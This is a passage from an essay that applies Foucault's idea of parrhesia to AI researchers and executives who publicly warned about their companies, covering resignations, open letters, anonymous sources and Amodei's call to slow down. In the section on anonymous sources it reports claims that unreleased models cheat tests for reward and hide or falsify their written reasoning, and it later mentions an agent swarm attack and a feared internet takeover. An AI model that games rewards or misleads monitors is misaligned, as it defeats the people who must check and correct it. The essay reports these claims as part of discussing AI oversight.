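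The same distinction applies to people who think the dangers are overstated. An employee discloses wrongdoing if he reveals that his company hid reassuring test results from lawmakers to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. A researcher who argues that lawful restrictions on AI will delay useful medicines is warning about a lawful activity.

The two acts can overlap. Transparency International's principles, which Strack attached to his evidence, extend protection to disclosures about dangers to health and safety. An employee who reveals secret results showing that a lawful product is dangerous would qualify, but he still has to reveal something. Edward Snowden, who disclosed secret mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, is another mixed case, because nobody could be sure at the time whether he was revealing an illegal programme or a lawful one that he thought wrong.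 The government maintained that its programmes were lawful, but in 2015 an American appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised one of them, the bulk collection of telephone records. Weiskopf's *The practice of parrhēsia and the transformation of managerial governmentality* quotes Snowden as saying that people have a moral obligation to act when legality and morality begin to separate.

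Weiskopf contrasts Snowden with employees of Volkswagen, the German carmaker that cheated on emissions rules. After American authorities exposed the fraud in 2015, the company offered some employees amnesty in return for information. Weiskopf compares this to a confession, because their superiors demanded that they speak.

| Act | Parrhesia? | Whistleblowing? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer tells his chief executive that a lawful training run is reckless, knowing that he may lose his job | Yes | No, because he reveals no wrongdoing |
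| A Volkswagen employee describes the emissions fraud to the company under an amnesty | No, because the company asked for the information and promised not to punish him | Yes |
| Snowden reveals secret surveillance under his own name | Yes | Yes, if the surveillance was wrongful |
| A professor with a secure post tells a conference that the danger from AI is large, or that it is small | No, because he risks nothing and criticises nobody | No |

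The Volkswagen employee could still be a parrhesiast if he said more than the company wanted to hear. If he told the managers offering the amnesty that they had known about the fraud, their promise might not protect him.

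## Departing AI researchers and what they risked

An AI researcher's warning usually makes the news on the day they resign. But researchers who had already criticised the company while it could still fire them are often stronger examples of parrhesia under Foucault's conditions.

### Criticism before leaving

Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were making no difference. In December Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she denied having resigned. Jeff Dean,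 who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication.

The five conditions do not depend on who ended Gebru's employment. She could have withdrawn the paper quietly and kept her job, and anyone who gives managers an ultimatum knows they may reject it. Dean's complaint matters more, because a parrhesiast has to make a reasonable effort to get things right. A peer-reviewed conference published the paper in March 2021, which suggests that Gebru made that effort.

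Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", without exceptions for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how Turner tried to keep Google from agreeing. He sent a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight procedures to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it on to senior policy staff. They never answered. He had lunch with Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and wanted him to threaten to resign. He also pointed out in an internal channel that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's ban on weapons and surveillance work, and had then told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed. Turner learned from a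 group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed. He left on 9 June and published a long account on 15 July.

A Google spokesman told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. The contract says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* adds that the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Google can therefore dispute Turner's claim that there are no restrictions, but it would find it harder to dispute his complaint that the restrictions do not bind anyone.

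Turner's charge against Hassabis is easy to check, since both statements are public. His charge against Dean is weaker. He wrote that he was "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least some binding terms. But Google might have refused even if Dean had threatened to leave, and Dean might have had less influence over a Pentagon contract than Turner supposed. Turner's original post, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, has an appendix of anticipated questions, including whether the people he criticised were saving their political capital.

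Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who left because AI might turn against humanity. She had stopped working in April, the day after news of the Pentagon contract, by using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, which went to colleagues inside the company, she asked them to "stay human". She objected mainly to what Google was already doing, but she did not call the larger dangers overstated, and she predicted that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil".

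The least clear case is that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on grounds of sex. She denies the discrimination. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, and outsiders have not seen the evidence on either side.

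The reason for her dismissal matters a great deal to her and to a court, but it would not show what she thought she was risking when she spoke. Even if OpenAI's account is true, she may have used parrhesia when she objected to the launch, provided she knew that her superiors wanted it and might punish her. If her own account is true, she may have been doing her job, like a civil servant giving frank advice to a minister he trusts, and the dismissal may have surprised her.

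### Two scientists with little to lose

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He wrote the same day that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Hinton spoke plainly, and there is no good reason to doubt that he believed what he said or thought he ought to say it. But he was wealthy and past the usual retirement age, and he had just praised the company best placed to hurt him. He admitted a wrong of his own when he expressed regret, but readers of the New York Times could not punish him for it.

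Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he disagrees with them about the danger. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He was at least as frank as Hinton, and he had a public-spirited reason to speak, since he thinks that fear of AI will lead to a few companies controlling it. But he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on AI and had no reason to object to his calling it safe. Hinton was similarly unlikely to anger Google by calling it responsible.

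The two researchers may each have risked their friendship by contradicting the other. Foucault would have counted this as danger if the speaker knew the friendship might end. But scientists contradict each other so often that public disagreement alone is poor evidence of such a risk.

LeCun took more of a risk with another opinion. While he was at Meta, he said repeatedly that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. By 2025 Meta was relying on them to reach superintelligence, so he was criticizing his employer's strategy. He left around the end of that year to found a company that builds AI differently. His view of language models is also one of his reasons for telling the public that the danger is overstated, but only the criticism of Meta was likely to harm him. Since founding the company, he has also had a commercial interest in being right about language models.

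### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement agreement

In 2024 many OpenAI employees earned more in equity than in salary. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how the company could take that equity back. When employees joined, they signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their equity units. This applied to vested units, because a separate clause already returned unvested ones to the company. Employees apparently gave this requirement little thought.

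The exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. They also barred signers from mentioning that the agreement existed, so they could not warn colleagues who had not left yet.

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had left because he was losing confidence in the company's direction. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the whistleblower support group AIWI, his first posts did not mention that he had refused to sign the company's exit papers. He confirmed this in a comment on 11 May and said that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He also said that he was still bound by the confidentiality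 promise he had made when he joined.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI also told former employees in a memo that it never had and never would, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the old ones, except where the clauses also bound the company. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of it and approved it. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, but AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

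Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign, and he seems to have lost none of it. That does not count against him, because he had no reason to expect OpenAI to give way. But it is more accurate to say that he was prepared to lose his equity for the truth than that he sacrificed it, as some people claim.

In the comment of 11 May he explained that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, but admitted "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet though". Refusing to sign was not yet frank speech, but it was at least a necessary first step, because signing would have made later criticism a breach of contract. On 4 June, when he and others published an open letter, he said plainly that he had left after losing confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly". Besides worrying about the shares, he had also written that he was a little scared of attention from the media.

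### Three letters

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned from rival companies in the same week of February 2026. Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. In his letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", including AI. He said he was proud of his work and felt called to write, study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". That might be a serious accusation, but he did not say which actions he meant, so Anthropic's leaders could have agreed with him without changing anything.

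Sharma, the only person who described his purpose almost in Foucault's terms, gave one of the weaker examples of parrhesia. But he presented courageous speech as what he would do next, and he may have said more to his managers than he could publish.

Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a New York Times essay, objecting specifically to the decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She pointed out that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She argued that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. She also thought OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Altman had defended advertisements that month as a way to keep ChatGPT free. The published accounts do not describe what either Hitzig or Sharma lost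 by speaking out.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, became the leader of a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, argues that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is hard to justify. It says the company has sped up the AI race by improving its own models and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and has helped Chinese companies through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It also says that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and that its distrust of OpenAI and China has made it harder for anyone to agree on a slower pace.

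The letter offers an explanation for the distrust. Anthropic defends building powerful AI on the grounds that its competitors would be less careful. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them, since the more trustworthy they seem, the weaker its excuse becomes. The letter attributes a similar motive to individual employees who see themselves as altruists, because they would find it very painful to learn that their work was doing harm. Zarkesh admits to having reasoned this way too, and to having fully noticed it only after leaving.

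Ross thought the parrhesiast tells people truths they could see for themselves but prefer not to. Zarkesh's letter fits that description better than a forecast about superintelligence does, because its readers are in a good position to examine their own motives. Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for its safety research and for delaying its next large training run, and calls its staff well-intentioned. This praise is unlikely to be flattery, because the letter also tells its readers that their careers may have made the world worse.

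A weakness of this argument is that a self-serving belief can still be true. Anthropic's distrust of its competitors may be convenient, but only evidence about those competitors could show whether it is also well founded.

### What Coxon gave up

Axios reported in a headline that Jacob Coxon "gave up his equity" to leave Anthropic. According to the article, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he said that employees must stay for six before any stock vests. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

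Kokotajlo had risked losing shares he had already earned. Coxon kept his earned shares but gave up others, the first of which he would have received two months later, in November, if he had kept quiet. No published report gives the number of shares he gave up, but they might have been worth a great deal, since Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

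Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This was a fair answer to people who suspected that his warning was meant to advertise how powerful the company's models were. It didn't apply to OpenAI, in which he still had a stake. But he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and suggested a temporary ban that would probably reduce the value of its shares, so it seems unlikely that he wrote the posts to protect them.

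At Stanford in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had not given up his OpenAI shares as well. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and agreed that it was blood money. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said he would donate the proceeds if he thought that would change anything. When Reich pressed him, he conceded that he was dodging the question. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good staying at Anthropic to work on safety, and that he might go back to a lab.

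None of the five conditions requires a speaker to be poor. Coxon's shares would be a problem if he had spoken to make money from them, but nothing suggests he did. They do count against him on Lorenzini's account, in which a parrhesiast has to live by what he says. Coxon did not quite do that, because he called the money blood money and kept it. His answer was still franker than it needed to be, since a vaguer one would have done his reputation less harm.

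### The five conditions applied

In the table, truth means only that the speaker believes what he says and has taken reasonable care to check it. Duty is judged by people's own accounts of their motives, because there is little other evidence. Danger counts as met if someone risked a job, money or a career by speaking, and as partly met if the only visible risk was to friendships and working relationships. Under Foucault's minimum, risking those relationships would fully meet the criterion, but then almost any critical resignation letter would pass.

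| | Frankness | Truth | Danger | Criticism | Duty | Reason for the hard marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | She risked her job, whichever side is right about how she lost it |
| Hinton | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Met | He was financially secure, and he criticised the field but praised Google |
| LeCun, on the dangers | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Met | His message suited his employer, and the people he criticised had little power over him |
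| Kokotajlo | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | He expected to lose most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI gave way |
| OpenAI executive | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Her words are not public, objecting may have been her job, and the reason for her dismissal is in dispute |
| Sharma | Partly met | Met | Unknown | Partly met | Met | He named no decision and no person, and stated no cost |
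| Hitzig | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | She criticised OpenAI by name, but any further cost is unknown |
| Turner | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | He challenged Google's leaders while they employed him; his charge against Dean is partly a guess, and he says so |
| Coxon | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | He was vague about his own estimate of the danger, and lost his shares by leaving rather than by speaking |
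| Liguori | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Her letter went to the people it criticised, but she had already decided to go |
| Zarkesh | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | The letter may have cost friendships, but it mentions no other risk |

### Whether a company can punish someone who has left

The marks for danger depend on how we answer the objection that a company cannot dismiss, demote or sideline someone who no longer works there. Foucault's parrhesiast is in danger from the person he criticises, so a researcher who resigns before speaking seems to have made himself safe. Hinton's explanation of why he left was close to this. If the objection is right, public resignations are mostly a way to avoid parrhesia.

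Gebru's ultimatum and Turner's message about Hassabis both reached managers who could still dismiss them, so speaking before they left carried a risk. For what people say after leaving, the best test is to imagine that the same person had resigned on the same day and kept quiet. Foucault's danger condition concerns speech, so it covers only the losses that person would have avoided by staying silent.

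Most of the financial losses in these stories came from leaving. Coxon would have lost his unvested Anthropic shares even if he had resigned silently, and Turner would have lost his salary. Such losses may show how strongly a person feels, but the company did not impose them because of what he said, and greater tolerance would not have prevented them.

Kokotajlo's case is the opposite because of the contract. He could have kept his shares by signing and staying quiet. OpenAI could still threaten to take them after he left, but only because he would not promise to refrain from criticism. So the objection fails for him, and it would have failed for any OpenAI employee who left before May 2024.

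OpenAI has since stopped using the clauses. According to AIWI, Anthropic began removing similar ones from its severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones against people who raise safety concerns. The researchers who left these two companies in 2026 therefore probably risked less under their contracts than Kokotajlo had, partly thanks to him. They would still have had duties of confidentiality, as he did.

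A former employee may also depend on the company to sell his shares. In 2024, holders of OpenAI's units could sell them only in sales the company organised. The terms of Coxon's OpenAI equity are not public, but if similar restrictions apply, the company he called irresponsible has some power over him, and he would have been safer if he had sold everything before speaking. The shares that make him look less sincere would then also put him in some danger.

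A company that cannot dismiss a critic might warn other employers not to hire him. In AI this threat seems weak now, at least for people with rare technical skills. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes fierce competition for top researchers. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his company's team, and then lost him to OpenAI. Shazeer was not a critic, but critics have found work too. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 now work at Anthropic. OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left Google, and he turned it down. Coxon talked about going back to a laboratory, so he presumably thought one would hire him.

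However, these are the people whose later careers are easy to follow. No list includes those who wanted to speak but kept quiet because they doubted they would find another job. Criticising one company may also make a researcher more attractive to its competitors, but that would not help someone who thinks all of them are reckless. Turner said he had not joined another AI company and was unemployed. He called leaving an easy decision because he could not keep working after Google signed the contract.

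A company could sue a former employee for revealing confidential information, and defending the case could ruin him even if he won. As far as is publicly known, no laboratory has sued any of the people in the table over a warning. A lawsuit therefore looks unlikely now, but Kokotajlo could not have been sure of that in 2024. Kokotajlo's group of signatories had a Harvard law professor, Lawrence Lessig, working for them without payment.

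The objection is weakest on friendships. Former colleagues often stay friends for years after one of them resigns, and a public accusation can end that. Turner criticised Stuart Russell, in whose laboratory he had worked for years, as well as Google. He wrote that Russell promised on stage to push his organisation towards a public statement on government pressure and to poll its members, and that neither the statement nor the poll ever appeared. Turner had already left the laboratory, so Russell could not dismiss him. But Turner could have left Google in protest without mentioning Russell, and by naming one of the best-known scientists in his own field, he risked a connection he might well have wanted to keep.

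Zarkesh's letter is the purest example, since by then the friendships may have been all that Anthropic's staff could still take away. Only the people involved could say how much those friendships mattered to Zarkesh and whether anyone ended one.

So the objection is right about Hinton and about most of the lost money, but wrong about Kokotajlo. For the others, the remaining danger is close to the minimum that Foucault named, the possible end of a relationship. That is enough for parrhesia on his account, though it is much less than newspaper readers tend to imagine when they learn that someone gave up a fortune.

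### Attention and money afterwards

People who leave with a warning can also gain from it. Coxon's announcement reached a very large audience overnight. One LessWrong user wrote that Kokotajlo had become "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter", and he now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In October 2026 Turner gave an interview on the future of the industry at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi.

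A later reward does not cancel an earlier risk. Plato would still have been brave to speak as he did to Dionysius if Dionysius had given him a palace for it. The reward matters if the speaker could count on it when he spoke. In early 2024, Kokotajlo had little evidence of how he would fare if he spoke out, because the people who had left OpenAI before him had signed and kept quiet. By September 2026, Coxon could see that researchers who had left over the previous two years had become well known and found work. He probably did not expect so many readers, but he had less reason than Kokotajlo to expect obscurity or ruin.

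Some of the reward comes from other researchers. When Turner shared *Why I left Google DeepMind* on LessWrong, he added a preface saying that his most cherished memories of the community were of people honouring "defiance in pursuit of goodness". He wrote that he had not won, but could at least say "I defied." Because a community that honours defiance makes it easier to criticise an employer, it is harder to know how much courage the criticism took. The essay lost him goodwill at Google but was likely to earn him some among people whose opinion he valued. He also risked goodwill in that community by criticising some of its heroes along with Google's executives.

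An audience can also draw a speaker away from the people he knows. At the summit, Turner told NDTV (*OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*) that OpenAI had been very bad for the world overall and ought to slow down on its own. He may be right, but he had never worked there, had turned down its approach, and was talking to a reporter thousands of miles from its offices. His internal message about Hassabis took more courage, though it reached far fewer people.

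Money is easier to assess as a motive than fame, because staying mostly paid better than warning the public. Turner remarked that researchers who leave one top laboratory for another usually collect a large bonus, and he gave up the chance of one. Nobody in the table is known to have made more by warning the public than they could have by staying. LeCun's case is the hardest to judge, because investors in his new company are betting on the same view of AI that he gives the public. That is a reason to ask about his interests, as Reich did about Coxon's.

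## Warnings from groups, anonymous sources, serving staff and executives

Most people who worry about what their AI company is doing do not resign over it. They may sign a letter with colleagues, talk to a reporter who promises not to name them, or stay in their jobs and publicly agree with someone who has resigned. Sometimes a chief executive publishes a warning. All of these warnings differ from Foucault's main examples, in which one named person criticises someone more powerful.

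### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that Kokotajlo helped organise. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024), Kokotajlo said that the current OpenAI employees feared retaliation.

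The signers wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that they know a great deal about the risks of their systems which they do not have to tell the public. They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation;
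- to let employees raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers were in effect asking for a parrhesiastic pact, like the herdsman in *The Bacchae*, who asked Pentheus for a promise of safety before giving his report. But they withheld most of what they had to report, explaining that confidentiality agreements allowed them to voice their concerns only to the companies. Kokotajlo was blunter in the newspaper, saying that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing" to be first.

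OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that it also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. A company hotline would meet only part of the second request, which also covered regulators and an outside organisation.

The seven named signers of 2024 still meet Foucault's conditions fairly well. They criticised companies that had some power over them, and there were too few of them to hide in a crowd. The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a harder case. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the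 tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning tools that could slow the use of AI to build better AI.

The copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic had 533 signatories and OpenAI had 330. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Coxon signed it six weeks before resigning. Both companies then endorsed it.

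Signing in a large group reduces the danger to each person. A company can fire one critic, but Anthropic could hardly have fired 533 people, nearly a tenth of its staff by one estimate, though it could still have singled out a few. The employer's endorsement removes more of the danger, since nobody expects to be punished for signing the same page as their chief executive. But someone who signed before knowing what their employer would do may have taken a real risk, even if the risk was gone by the time their name became public.

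The letter would fail the criticism condition even if signing it had been dangerous. It blames the competitive pressure facing "each company—and country" but accuses nobody of giving in to it, so any of the companies could agree with the letter without changing what it was doing.

It also makes frankness harder, since a parrhesiast gives his own opinion, while a joint letter contains only what all its signers can accept. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for leaving the threat to human life vague, because this let more people sign. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the letter "softpedaling". Soares pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement that opened with the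 promise of better commutes would look bad. Both are probably right, because the vagueness made the letter more effective but left readers knowing less about what any one signer believed.

The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with one another, as the comments from seventy of them show. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Scholz's comment is closer to parrhesia than the letter is, because he speaks for himself and criticises his employer, though politely and by implication.

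Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, explained that a joint letter, unlike a single speaker, can make coordination possible by letting people at the various laboratories, and in China and the United States, all see that the others want to slow down too. For that purpose, the number of signatures matters more than any signer's courage. An Anthropic employee who publicly called the letter alarmist would have contradicted his chief executive and several founders, and might well have needed more courage than the colleagues who signed it.

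### Sources without names

On 24 November 2026 Axios published a report citing more than two dozen people. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes them as familiar with internal discussions at the two companies, while Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) calls them all employees. The first description could also include advisers or former employees.

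The sources said that the companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, and that controlling these models in tests had become difficult and at times impossible. They gave two reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and the more capable models have become better at cheating to get the reward. Developers also watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but some of the newest models hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

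OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In their quoted replies, neither company denied that the models were hard to control. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report included no response from executives to this concern.

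An anonymous source can be blunt, but like someone who leaks documents through WikiLeaks, he avoids publicly committing himself to being the person who spoke. He does make a similar commitment to the reporter, who normally knows who he is and will stop trusting him if he turns out to have lied. But readers can't tell whether he tested the models himself or heard about them from someone else, and if the models prove easy to control, readers can't ask him why he thought otherwise.

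This commitment does not strictly require a legal name. One OpenAI employee on the *Pacing the Frontier* list appears as Roon, the name he uses online. He said he had signed with his real name and the organisers preferred his online one. Readers who have followed his account for years can hold him to what he wrote, which they could not do with an anonymous signatory.

Defenders of anonymous sources can reply that anonymity is itself evidence that the speaker is in danger, since people rarely hide from a listener who welcomes what they say. One case at OpenAI gives this some support. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. By their account, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and Wiblin thought all the reasons weak. OpenAI later referred to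 a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals grew out of an investigation into leaks. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, but that is probably not why OpenAI dismissed them, since it had endorsed the letter and more than 300 of their colleagues had signed it. Whatever the true reason, an OpenAI employee who read about the case would hesitate to talk to a journalist.

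But this reply shows that speaking openly would be dangerous, and the source avoids most of that danger by withholding his name. The company could still find out who he is. Taking that risk can require courage and may satisfy Foucault's danger condition, but it doesn't make the source any franker than the courtier who tells the king that "people are saying" the taxes are unjust.

People may withhold their names for reasons other than fear of their employer. Dozens of the anonymous signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name, though some may have signed before they knew he had. Others may have wanted to avoid reporters or strangers on the internet, or to keep a future employer from finding their names on a list. A source may also stay anonymous because he is exaggerating or retaliating against a colleague.

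How much a source's anonymity matters depends on the claim. An outside evaluator with access to the models could check whether they hide their reasoning without knowing who first said so. Several sources also said that their executives were out of touch with the risks. This was the most parrhesiastic claim in the report, because it criticised people with power over the sources, and it is also the claim where readers most need to know who is speaking. It deserves more weight from a researcher who briefs the executives every week than from someone who has never met them and may only be repeating rumours.

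Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testifying under their own names would bind the employees to what they said. If Congress compelled the testimony, though, only what they volunteered could be parrhesia.

### Hubinger and Marks

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks expressed much the same fears under their own names while still employed at Anthropic. Both replied publicly to Coxon within about a day of his resignation. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and wrote that the company was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to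 Nolan, Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Both men spoke plainly, and there is no reason to think that either was insincere. It is less clear whether speaking put them in danger. Anthropic could have dismissed them, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it an awkward time for its researchers to discuss human extinction.

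On one reading, this was a parrhesiastic pact. Anthropic's leaders let people they had power over tell them something unwelcome. Like the herdsman, Hubinger and Marks would still have needed some courage to rely on the pact.

On the other reading, they said what the company permits and suffered nothing for it. Wiblin reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. This may include outcomes in which people survive, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, but an employee who gives a number like Hubinger's would not shock his chief executive. A few days later Amodei published his own call for a slower pace, and Hubinger took very little risk in publicly agreeing with him the same day. Hubinger wrote that "if we are to survive, we must pace the frontier", in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So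 Dangerous* (2026) reproduces.

The second reading seems right for most of what they wrote. Saying that the whole industry is frightened blames the race, and Anthropic's leaders say the same. But a company that markets itself on safety could well resent two of the remarks, and if there was a pact, it covered these. Hubinger said that the company had no plan for its central problem, which was also an admission about his own work, since he leads alignment science there. Marks named commercial pressure as a reason for carrying on, though he did not single out Anthropic.

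Later events do little to decide between the readings. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, still described Hubinger as working on alignment at Anthropic on 24 November, but an employee would keep his job whether the pact had worked or nobody had minded what he said. A critic could also lose other things, such as invitations to important meetings, and outsiders would probably never learn of it.

It would be more revealing if a serving employee wrote under his own name that Anthropic should cancel its next model or that Amodei's strategy was wrong, or if a senior researcher posted that his colleagues' estimates of extinction risk were baseless and embarrassing. Coxon and Zarkesh left before they published their harsher criticism. They may have doubted that the company would tolerate it, or may just have been unwilling to continue work they thought was wrong.

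Speech that carries no risk for the speaker can still inform the public. Marks's claim that senior employees worry more than junior ones would be hard for an outsider to discover, and it could be true whether or not he risked anything by making it. But the company decides what speech it will tolerate. If it lets its staff talk freely about extinction but discourages them from talking about its customers or its lobbying, the public will hear a great deal about extinction and may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to say about the other subjects.

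### Amodei's essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that, he writes, AI has been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

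Foucault says that a king generally cannot use parrhesia. A chief executive resembles a king only inside his company, and people outside it can hurt him, so whether Amodei was using parrhesia depends on which readers he was addressing.

He was not a parrhesiastes towards his employees, because he can dismiss them. He does depend on them as a group, as Pericles depended on the assembly, since they could leave for a competitor. But hundreds of them had signed a letter in July that took a similar position, so he had no reason to expect a revolt.

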